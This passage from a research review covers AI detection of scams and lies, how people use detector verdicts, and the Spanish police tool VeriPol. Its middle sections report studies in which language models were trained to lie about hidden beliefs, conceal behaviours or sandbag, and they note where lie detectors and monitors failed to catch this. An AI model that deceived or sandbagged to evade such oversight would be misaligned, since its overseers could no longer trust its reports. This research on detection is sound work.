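Claude had a low false-alarm rate on rentals but a high one on job offers. In a smaller test with 80 fraudulent and 20 legitimate recruitment conversations, it intervened in 77 of the fraudulent conversations and 17 of the legitimate ones. Qwen, which had never intervened over a rental, did so in 16 of the 20 legitimate job conversations. GPT-4o intervened in 14 and Llama in all 20. GPT-4.1 mini did not intervene in any legitimate conversation, but it intervened in only 45 of the 80 scams.

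Some of these interventions may have been mild, since advice to check with the employer counts the same as an order to stop. Still, a change of subject took Claude from almost never raising a false alarm to nearly always raising one. Gemini's threshold had shifted similarly between interrogations and conversations about friends.

### Giving the model something to compare with

Showing the model known scams may reduce false alarms, because the model then doesn't have to rely on a general sense that a message looks suspicious. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

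*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) describes a scam detector that uses retrieval. The model picks out a message's features, such as its urgency and what it asks the reader to do. The detector uses these features to search confirmed scams and company policies, and the model then gives a scam score and an explanation. In a preliminary test with ChatGPT-4, retrieval cut the false-positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5% and the share of scams missed from 7.3% to 5.8%. Both error rates fell, so the model became better at telling scams from legitimate messages (d′ rose from about 2.4 to 3.4).

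Chan and Chan don't say how many messages they used in the test, and the scams were synthetic. Their sample of the reference collection includes several near-copies, such as two alerts about an unauthorised charge that differ only in their last words. If the test scams were equally repetitive, most would have had a close match in the collection, so the lack of a match would have been a good sign that a message was legitimate. A new kind of scam would also lack a close match, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to test the system on emerging tactics.

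Outside information can also mislead a model. Topcuoglu and colleagues added safety ratings for the websites linked in a message, and told models to answer "scam" if any link was unsafe. GPT-4 Turbo then caught only about 10% of scams, down from 83% without the ratings. The researchers don't explain the drop, but the model may have taken a favourable rating, or the lack of a bad one, as evidence that the whole message was safe.

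### False alarms on legitimate messages

False-positive rates in these studies range from zero to 100%.

| Legitimate messages | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat (Lu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 | 0.5% |
| | Mistral Fraud | 60.2% |
| Korean conversations (Kim and colleagues) | Two fine-tuned small models | 4 of 1,426 each (0.3%) |
| | GPT-4o | 38 of 1,426 (2.7%) |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 351 of 1,426 (24.6%) |
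| Mixed legitimate messages (Chan and Chan) | ChatGPT-4 | 17.2% |
| | ChatGPT-4 with retrieval | 3.5% |
| Conversations resembling scams (Adnan and colleagues) | Their own system | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rental enquiries (Xu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Job offers (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 20 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
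| | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The choice of legitimate messages seems to matter as much as the choice of model. Adnan and colleagues chose innocent conversations that looked like scams, and their system did worst on genuine wrong-number chats, flagging two out of ten. Several samples are also small. One false alarm in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, and five in 76 with up to 15%.

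The lowest rate among the larger tests comes from Kim and colleagues, and it is probably unrealistically low. Their scams were transcripts of real phone fraud from police files, while the legitimate conversations came from financial consultations, a general collection of Korean dialogue and simulated calls from police officers. A fine-tuned model could separate the two partly by recognising where a transcript came from, as classifiers could with the hotel reviews. The simulated police calls do make the test harder, because scammers often impersonate officials. Fine-tuning also worked less well for two other models trained the same way, which were right only 86% and 63% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

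The harm from a given error rate depends on which messages the detector checks. If one message in fifty were a scam, only about 10% of the messages ChatGPT-4 flagged at its original error rates would be scams. Retrieval would raise that to about 35%. These figures are relevant to software that scans every incoming message, as some scam alerts on phones do.

People who ask a chatbot about a message are usually already suspicious of it. More than half of the "Is this a scam?" posts in ScamBenchmark were about actual scams. If half the messages people asked about were scams, 84% of ChatGPT-4's scam flags would be correct without retrieval and 96% with it. The true figures would probably be lower, because a legitimate message that worries its recipient is also more likely to fool the model.

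## Deceptive text written by language models

Scammers know that their messages are false, but it is much harder to say what a language model knows when it writes something false. Models often make mistakes, such as citing a book that doesn't exist, and a judge that flags those mistakes is checking facts rather than detecting deception. Researchers therefore usually say that a model lies only if it contradicts its own belief, where "belief" is shorthand for what the model's answers, reasoning or activations indicate that it treats as true.

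### What counts as a model's lie

Liars' Bench, a collection of model lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, uses this definition, which doesn't require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest with the same definition in July 2026, gives an example. A model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then states that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie, but the reply wouldn't deceive anyone who read all of it.

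*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains that a language model's false statement may not be a lie. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing how it behaves when the owner is clearly sceptical would help distinguish the two. Researchers can similarly test a model by varying what its listener seems to believe.

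Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the person writing such prompts probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor speaking false lines, rather than trying to deceive anyone.

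A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning. They think it had probably come to believe this, in which case its false answers were sincere.

Researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and checking whether the answer changes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples this way in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with more information. In many of the doubtful cases, the model had switched to the user's opinion. Such a switch is hard to interpret because a model's answers also vary at random from one attempt to the next.

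Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a different problem in one part of Liars' Bench, where models may give wrong answers to avoid helping someone do harm. An automated checker disputed the answer key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but where the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is labelled as lying.

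Asking models about their own hidden behaviours is also unreliable. When asked about four behaviours it had never been trained to show, Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier experiments used, falsely admitted to each one on 18% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

### Judges given false explanations

A judge may also have to assess an argument written by another model. In an early test, *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024), GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 wrote more than 10,000 false justifications that defended wrong exam answers or attacked right ones. The same four models then judged whether each answer was correct.

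GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% without a justification to about 20% with one, as every justification argued for the wrong verdict. More capable judges resisted the justifications only slightly better. The bare assertion "this answer is correct" misled the smallest Llama but was much less effective on GPT-3.5.

Models assigned to defend a wrong answer may not have been lying, because their instructions stated that the answer had already been proved correct. The test showed that the judges were easy to persuade, but it included no honest explanations, so it didn't measure whether they could tell deceptive explanations from sincere ones.

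The fabricated-evidence study by Wan and colleagues comes closer to deception, because GPT-4.1 was given accurate news articles and wrote false claims from them. Judges rated how much they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. The table gives their average ratings for the hardest claims, which stayed close to the original article but distorted its conclusion.

| Judge | Claim alone | With fabricated evidence |
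|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-turbo (reasoning) | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 3.39 |

On these claims, the judges lost between 44% and 83% of their original accuracy. Stronger models weren't clearly harder to mislead. GPT-5 gave the lowest ratings of the five models before it was shown the evidence, but its rating then rose by about two points, compared with 1.4 for the much weaker Llama. Llama may simply have been less responsive to evidence of any kind. Ratings also varied by subject, and GPT-5's final rating was 3.2 for health claims and 4.1 for sports.

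A higher rating isn't always a failure of judgment, because a judge that can't look anything up has some reason to believe several credible reports that agree. Human experts found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. The practical effects were still serious, since in 29% of cases the evidence turned cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, into riskier advice. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model first assess why someone might have produced the evidence. Such a warning is useful only if it doesn't make the judge equally suspicious of genuine evidence.

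### What a judge knows and what a probe reads

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with probes on the same kind of material. Six small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argued for right and wrong answers to exam questions on subjects such as law, ethics and nutrition. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged whether each argument was deceptive. GPT-4o was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate in most comparisons, but its lead was smaller when a reasoning model had written the argument.

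Probes, which here classified an argument from the activations of the model that wrote it, were more accurate for larger models. Their accuracy was close to chance for the smallest models, 70% to 80% for those with at least 7 billion parameters, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers also removed the information that a probe had used and trained a new probe on what remained. They could repeat this about 20 times on a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 times on some larger ones before accuracy fell to chance. The probes therefore relied on many signals rather than one distinct signal of deception, and some of these may have reflected other differences between the arguments.

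Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception. The task also partly tested whether the judges could answer the underlying questions. A judge with the right answer could label every argument for another answer deceptive without detecting anything suspicious in it, which may explain much of GPT-4o's lead over its smaller version.

EleutherAI isolated this use of knowledge in an experiment with 120 trivia questions, 60 that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, that the model was sorry but didn't know. The reply was false for the questions Gemma could answer, but its wording gave no clue to which those were. Three judges still told the two groups apart with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge model could answer the question itself predicted which replies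 were false even better, with an AUC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate which questions another model can answer.

This probably helps explain why reading text worked so well in the contest. EleutherAI's best text-only method had an average AUC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.945. Most of the example lies EleutherAI lists from the contest are false statements of general knowledge, such as that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. The method would be less useful against a false report about work that only the suspect model had seen.

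### The kinds of lies that detectors miss

Liars' Bench includes lies that models told because of a prompt and lies that researchers had trained them to tell. Kretschmar and colleagues reported that two leading families of detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, and that detectors didn't carry over from one type of lie to another.

Hopkins and colleagues hoped that better training examples would solve this problem. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on its own lies, which raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies included in training. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. After training on other kinds of lies, the model could barely detect deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. However, training on examples of models pretending to lack one ability did help it detect models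 playing chess badly on purpose. Similarity between the training and test situations seemed to matter more than whether both involved lying.

Qwen3-235B, a large model with no extra training, did much better, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. However, some transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which would reveal the answer to any judge that could see it. Models did better when the researchers asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when they asked "did you lie?"

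Each of the five probes that EleutherAI tested after the contest gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. This is worse than missing lies, because a user who trusted such a probe on that dataset would accuse honest models more often than lying ones.

A detector can also learn to recognise the author. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested text classifiers meant to detect sandbagging. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when it compared texts from a single model. They had learned to tell the models apart, much as classifiers could exploit the different sources of the hotel reviews. Lin and colleagues also found that a language model monitoring for sandbagging tended to mistake errors for deceit because it treated wrong answers as suspicious.

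### Prompted and trained liars in "Did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the most thorough of these tests. They had 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answers.

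They then trained models to lie about themselves. They produced 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, with hidden behaviours such as inventing citations or doing badly at maths questions in English. One version treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form and writes in its private reasoning that the user is female. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it replies that it has no information.

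A model could learn to produce that denial as a reflex, so the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning clearly expressed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. Of the models with a secret about gender, the older Qwen acted on it in 60% of such tasks and the newer one in 78%. A comparable model from Liars' Bench did so in 49%. The models that hid their maths ability reasoned about hiding it on 94% of new questions.

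The table shows the balanced accuracy of four detectors, where guessing would score 50%. Figures are medians, except for the judge's score on prompted lies, which is the range across the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the reasoning and the answer | 95–97% | 82% |
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model writes its answer | 85% | 52% |
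| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans to yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score of the 31 models. The Did-You-Lie probe reached only 73% on it, compared with a median of 82% across all the models.

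The judge improved partly because it had reasoning to read. It scored between 74% and 99% on most models, but only 52% to 60% on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. GPT-5.5 Pro would have recognised many of their false answers, but without the reasoning it presumably couldn't tell whether the model was lying or mistaken. These older models are also among the least capable in the test.

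The judge's 82% on trained lies has a similar explanation. The researchers had trained the models to write down the hidden belief, then discarded any lie where the belief didn't appear in the reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning therefore had evidence of every lie, and the score doesn't measure how well it would do against a model that left the hidden belief out of its reasoning. Even with this advantage, the judge would be a poor screening tool. If it were equally accurate on lies and truths, and one answer in fifty were a lie, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

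The other detectors' scores fell for more than one reason. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about gender in a prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still performed at chance, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie even in a model without special training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85% on the prompted version, which suggests that the training caused its drop.

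Much of the gap between the two probes comes from their thresholds. Both had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they ranked lies above honest answers about equally well. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. If the bell-curve model holds, an AUC of 0.75 means a d′ of about 0.95, and a threshold that flags 1% of truths would catch about 8% of lies. That gives a balanced accuracy of 54%, close to the Apollo probe's 52%. The best possible threshold would give about 68%, and the Did-You-Lie probe was near that. The Apollo probe's scores may therefore contain more information about lying than its near-chance accuracy suggests.

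Small errors in setting a threshold can also make a detector look much better than it is. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* introduced the Apollo probe and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of lies.

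The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model almost certainly has no hidden goal", though a detector could still help auditors decide what to investigate. The 13 models they trained to lie are imperfect stand-ins for a model that learned to deceive on its own, because all 13 come from two closely related models and the researchers didn't train any of them to evade the detectors.

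### Falsehoods that nobody built for a test

Some models give false answers even though no researcher trained them to do so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies two Chinese Qwen3 models that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge that their training suppresses.

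When the researchers showed a model its own answers as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored in this way. Asking it directly whether its last answer was inaccurate worked less well. The smaller Qwen model called its answer inaccurate more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

The labels in this test record whether an answer matched established facts, not whether the model believed it. A correct answer on one attempt makes it more plausible that a wrong answer on the next is a lie, but the model could also be unsure and produce different answers by chance.

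### How human and machine lies differ

The main theories about human lies don't transfer easily to models. Reality monitoring assumes that people telling the truth are describing memories. A model asked to review a hotel has never stayed there, so neither its true details nor its false ones come from memories of a stay. Inventing a long story is also hard for a person, but it is probably not much harder for a model than summarising a real one.

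There is little evidence about how language models word their lies. EleutherAI noticed that models could deny a true statement at once but sometimes hedged before asserting a false one, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. The style of the lies in its contest depended on how the organisers had trained each model. Some models lied in a single word, while one wrote that Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta". A cue learned from one model may therefore fail on another, just as cues to human lies reverse between lies about opinions and lies about plans.

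A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations, read its reasoning and record its activations, which isn't possible with a person. The lies in these tests were also mostly about facts that a judge could know, whereas the human lies in psychology experiments are often about feelings or private experiences. High accuracy in detecting models' lies therefore doesn't mean that models are worse liars than people.

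The two kinds of lies also overlap, because people can ask a model to write or improve a lie for them. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model was better than people at wording lies so that an automated classifier labeled them as true.

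## What people do with a detector's verdict

Most proposals for using lie detectors leave the final decision to a person who sees the machine's verdict and can reject it. In experiments, though, people have mostly made the verdicts less accurate. One reason for involving them is the hope that they will notice things software misses. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* gives the example of someone who says they will travel to London and take the Tube from Stansted Airport, which the Tube doesn't serve. This would make a reader who knows London suspicious, but a program that counts words would miss it.

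### Overruling a classifier

Kleinberg and Verschuere trained a classifier on most of their 1,640 statements about people's plans, then showed 325 of the remaining statements to 586 people. Each person rated five statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive) and earned £1.25, plus £0.25 for each correct judgment. One group saw only the statements. For the other two groups, the slider started at the classifier's score. The researchers described this score in the instructions as an AI program's judgment, but didn't give the program's accuracy. One group could move the slider anywhere, and the other by at most 10 points. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each statement, which came from about three people.

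| | Accuracy | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 60% | 76% | 1.0 |
| People alone | 50% | 78% | 24% | 0.1 |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 76% | 25% | 0.0 |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 74% | 60% | 0.9 |

When judges could overrule the classifier, their accuracy fell to chance. They agreed with it on 47% of statements, the same rate as judges who never saw its score. Given how often the judges and the classifier each called a statement deceptive, they would have agreed about 46% of the time by chance. The judges seem to have ignored the score completely, even though the slider they used to answer started at that score.

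The 10-point limit on adjustments preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, but people still shifted its verdicts toward "truthful." The share of truthful statements wrongly judged to be lies fell from 40% to 26%, and the share of lies correctly identified fell from 76% to 60%. Since d′ hardly changed, raising the classifier's threshold for calling a statement a lie could have achieved much the same result without human readers.

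Another proposal is to send people only the cases that are hard for the classifier. Kleinberg and Verschuere looked at the 180 statements with scores near the middle of the scale. The classifier was right about 62% of them, people who could adjust its score by up to 10 points about 59%, and people free to overrule it about 55%. These differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that people helped.

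### Verdicts on request

A false accusation of lying damages the reputation of the accused, and the accuser may be held responsible. Because people are poor at spotting lies, it is often safer not to accuse anyone. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* that a machine might change this by giving the accuser something else to blame.

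Researchers tested whether a machine makes people more accusatory. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader later believed the false one. They used the statements to train a version of BERT to detect lies. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 if they were right. The judges knew that half the statements were lies, and that accusing a writer could cost the writer a bonus whether or not the accusation was correct.

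The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw its verdict. The other two could request it for £0.05, but for one of these groups it turned out to be unavailable. The verdict was simply "true" or "false", and judges had to guess how reliable it was. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| | Statements called lies | Lies caught (of 255) | Truths called lies (of 255) | Accuracy |
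|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Verdict on request | 32% | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Requested verdict unavailable | 23% | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| Algorithm alone | 64% | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Without a detector's verdict, people accused only 19% of writers of lying, although they knew half the statements were lies. When people could request a verdict, 31% did. Those who requested one followed 94% of "true" verdicts and 85% of "false" ones. People who saw the verdict without asking followed 87% of "true" verdicts but only 40% of "false" ones.

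Compared with the group without an algorithm, the group that always saw the verdict caught more than twice as many lies and made only three more false accusations, while the group that could request the verdict made 21 more. The difference in accuracy between the two groups with access to the verdict is small enough to be due to chance.

The low 40% figure may come from a mixture of two kinds of people. Suppose that the 31% who would have requested a verdict follow 85% of accusations, while everyone else ignores the algorithm and accuses about 20% of writers as usual. The expected accusation rate after a "false" verdict is then

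0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% ≈ 40%

which matches what happened. Von Schenk and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the overall accusation rates.

Most of the increase in accusations seems to come from seeing the verdict, not from more suspicious people choosing to ask for one. When the verdict was available, the gap between people who asked for it and people who did not was 38 percentage points. When it was unavailable, those who had asked accused 28% of writers and those who had not asked accused 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

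It is less clear that people were shifting the blame. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers, suggests in Cosmos' *Lie-detecting AIs could make people accusative* that AI could become a convenient excuse. But how guilty people expected to feel about a false accusation didn't predict whether they requested a verdict. They were more likely to request one if they thought the algorithm was better than the average person, which suggests many wanted to be accurate. To test blame-shifting directly, researchers could tell some judges that they will have to justify any accusation to the writer, and see whether this makes them more likely to want a verdict.

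### Resistance to confident accusations

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte and colleagues had 373 participants each read ten accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, half of them containing embedded lies. Each account came with a verdict that the researchers had generated and presented as a detector's. The verdicts were right either 54% or 89% of the time, and the researchers told each participant which figure applied. Participants saw each verdict on a slider, with greater confidence nearer the ends, and gave their own judgment on an identical slider. They received no bonus for accuracy, and the writers of the accounts faced no consequences.

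Participants' ratings differed more from the machine's when it was more confident, especially when it was confident that someone was lying. On a scale from 0 (certainly deceptive) to 100 (certainly truthful), their ratings averaged 19 points higher than the machine's for accounts it judged deceptive and 5 points lower for accounts it judged truthful.

The larger departures from confident verdicts don't necessarily mean that confidence put people off. For example, a reader might rate an account 60 without help and always settle halfway between that rating and the machine's. A hesitant accusation of 44 would move the reader to 52, which is 8 points from the machine's rating. A confident accusation of 4 would make the reader much more suspicious, moving them to 32, but that is 28 points from the machine's rating.

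The averages suggest that participants behaved somewhat like this reader. The machine's ratings must have averaged about 25 for accounts it judged deceptive and 75 for those it judged truthful, while people's ratings averaged roughly 44 and 70. People moved only part of the way toward the machine's ratings, especially when it judged an account deceptive. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that a machine's low confidence led users to reject even accurate advice, which also makes it doubtful that people generally dislike confident machines.

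People using the 89% model had an AUC of 0.76, lower than the 0.90 the model achieved alone. With the 54% model, people scored 0.57, not significantly better than the model's 0.54. Their average rating still differed by about 20 points depending on the weaker model's verdict, compared with about 30 points for the stronger one. People seem to have relied too much on the weaker model, which was barely better than guessing, and too little on the stronger one. Those who thought they were better than the model tended to depart further from its verdicts.

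### Why the two results are compatible

In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who requested a verdict followed most accusations. Participants in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues resisted them. The main difference is probably that everyone in the second experiment saw the verdict, whether or not they wanted it. A better comparison is therefore with the people in the first experiment who always saw the verdict, and they rejected 60% of accusations.

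Another difference is that people who paid for a verdict didn't know the algorithm's accuracy and tended to have a high opinion of it, while Loconte and colleagues' participants knew the exact figure and resisted the verdicts even when it was 89%. The researchers suggest that knowing the accuracy can discourage people from blindly following an accusation. They may be right, but every participant was told the figure, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without it. It also had no group without a detector, so even the verdicts people resisted may have made them more accusatory than they would otherwise have been.

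Payment and consequences also differed. One experiment could separate these explanations by letting only half the participants choose whether to see the verdict and telling only half of each group how accurate the detector is.

### Before or after people form an opinion

Timing may matter too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television game in which two contestants each choose to split a prize or try to steal it. Contestants nearly always say they will split, but 46% choose to steal. Participants could win $5 for a correct prediction. Some were shown an algorithm's flags on four of the 20 clips, marking them as very likely to end in a split or a steal, and three of the four flags were right.

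When flags appeared before the clip, the difference between people's predictions for clips flagged "steal" and those flagged "split" was more than five times as large as without flags, and accuracy rose significantly. Flags that appeared after the clip had a much weaker effect and didn't significantly improve accuracy. One explanation is that people look for evidence that supports their first impression, so an early flag shapes how they watch the clip. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also point out that Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges saw the classifier's score after reading the statement, which could be why they ignored the score.

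An early warning would presumably also make people rely more on flags that are wrong, which matters most where lies are rare.

Another approach is to have a person and a machine judge each case separately, with a second person deciding if they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten sets of earlier data that included medical diagnoses, headlines and hotel reviews. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the machine's advice. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own view only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the machine 71% of the time when it was correct.

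The procedure is less promising for lies because it needs people who are good at the task. If each person is right with probability h, the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The combined verdict is right when the first person and the machine are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person is also right. If the machine is right 69% of the time and each person 50% of the time, the combined verdict is right only about 60% of the time. People would have to be right about 60% of the time for the procedure to do better than the machine alone, and the human average is 54%.

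The hotel-review results show the same weakness. Without help, people were right only 51% of the time. The independent procedure still did better than plain advice, but in three of the comparisons it did worse than advice with an explanation. People and the machine also disagreed about nearly half the reviews, so the procedure would often need a second reader.

### Fact-checks from a chatbot

Readers may respond differently to a fact-check, because they can sometimes tell whether a claim is true from what they already know. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people always saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose to open it, some saw a fact-check by a person, and some saw none. About half the participants said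 whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. The researchers measured discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three correctly and four incorrectly, and was unsure about 13. People who always saw its checks had 4.5 points less discernment than those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

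Comparing the human checks with ChatGPT's doesn't show that readers trust people more than machines. The human checks always gave the correct verdict, and nobody told participants that a person had written them. They helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, for which ChatGPT usually gave no clear answer. The researchers also collected the results for the human checks a year later.

ChatGPT's errors misled people. Belief fell by about 13 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by about 9 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about. When the checks were optional, people who opened one were 29 points more likely to believe a correctly labelled false headline than people who didn't. The checks may not have caused this, because people may have opened them mainly for headlines they already believed.

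A newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used a much better fact-checker, GPT-5.1 with web search. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines, discussed each one with the chatbot, and then rated it again. The researchers gave some versions of the chatbot a left-wing outlook and sources, and others right-wing ones. Trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the reader's. Wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust. A better model therefore helps readers because it is right more often, not because they have become good at spotting its mistakes. Since people rated each headline twice, they may also have changed some ratings because they felt they were expected to.

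*CANDY* (2025) found that people checking Chinese claims with a language model's help did better than the model alone. For claims from after 2023, the model alone was right 71% of the time. People using it were right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on their education, and 77% to 87% if they could also search the web. They could draw on their own knowledge or look for evidence, which someone judging a stranger's account of weekend plans usually can't do.

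### What a human in the loop secures

Human review often reduces the number of accusations without making them more reliable. Suppose one statement in fifty is a lie and the error rates from von Schenk and colleagues' experiment still apply. Among 1,000 statements, their algorithm alone would catch 16 of the 20 lies and wrongly flag about 460 true statements. People who always saw its verdict would catch about seven lies and wrongly accuse about 235 honest writers. In either case, only about 3% of the accusations would be correct. People who knew that lies were rare would probably accuse fewer writers, but they would also miss more lies.

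Participants in lie-detection experiments often gave writers the benefit of the doubt, but an organisation can't assume that its staff will protect people from a machine's mistakes in the same way. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions when they thought an AI had made them. That study was about grading, though, and giving someone a low mark may feel less personal than calling them a liar.

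A human reviewer also gives the accused someone to hold responsible. That is useful, but it doesn't make the decision more accurate, and it is less useful if the reviewer can blame the detector for a false accusation.

These lie-detection experiments gave participants little besides the statement or clip and the detector's verdict. Participants couldn't question the speaker, ask for a receipt or check a record. An insurance investigator who asks for a repair invoice may well do better than one who only rereads the claim. A company could test whether its reviewers do better than the detector alone by comparing their decisions with the detector's on old cases in which the truth later emerged.

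## Detectors in use against fraud and disinformation

VeriPol, a program used by Spain's National Police, is the best-documented detector of deception in real written statements. From October 2018, officers could use it to estimate the probability that a report of violent robbery was false. People often made such false reports to claim insurance for a phone or bag that had not been stolen. The police stopped using VeriPol six years later without publishing any study of its accuracy in daily use.

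### How VeriPol scored robbery reports

The tool was trained on 1,122 police reports from 2015, of which 588 were false, according to *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018). One experienced officer spent two years sorting the reports and set aside many that were hard to classify. Police later described firmer grounds for the labels to the researchers behind *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay and colleagues, 2025), a human-rights evaluation. They said the reports came from closed cases with proof that the report was true or false, and that the proof of a false report was usually a confession.

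VeriPol is a word-counting classifier that also uses grammatical features. "Insurance", "lawyer", "helmet" and "iPhone" raise the probability that a report is false, while "bus", "doctor" and "beard" lower it. The developers say this is because real victims describe the attacker and the struggle, whereas people who invent a robbery describe the stolen goods and claim to have seen little. But if a motorcyclist in a helmet grabs someone's bag from behind, the victim will also have seen little and will have to use many of the same words.

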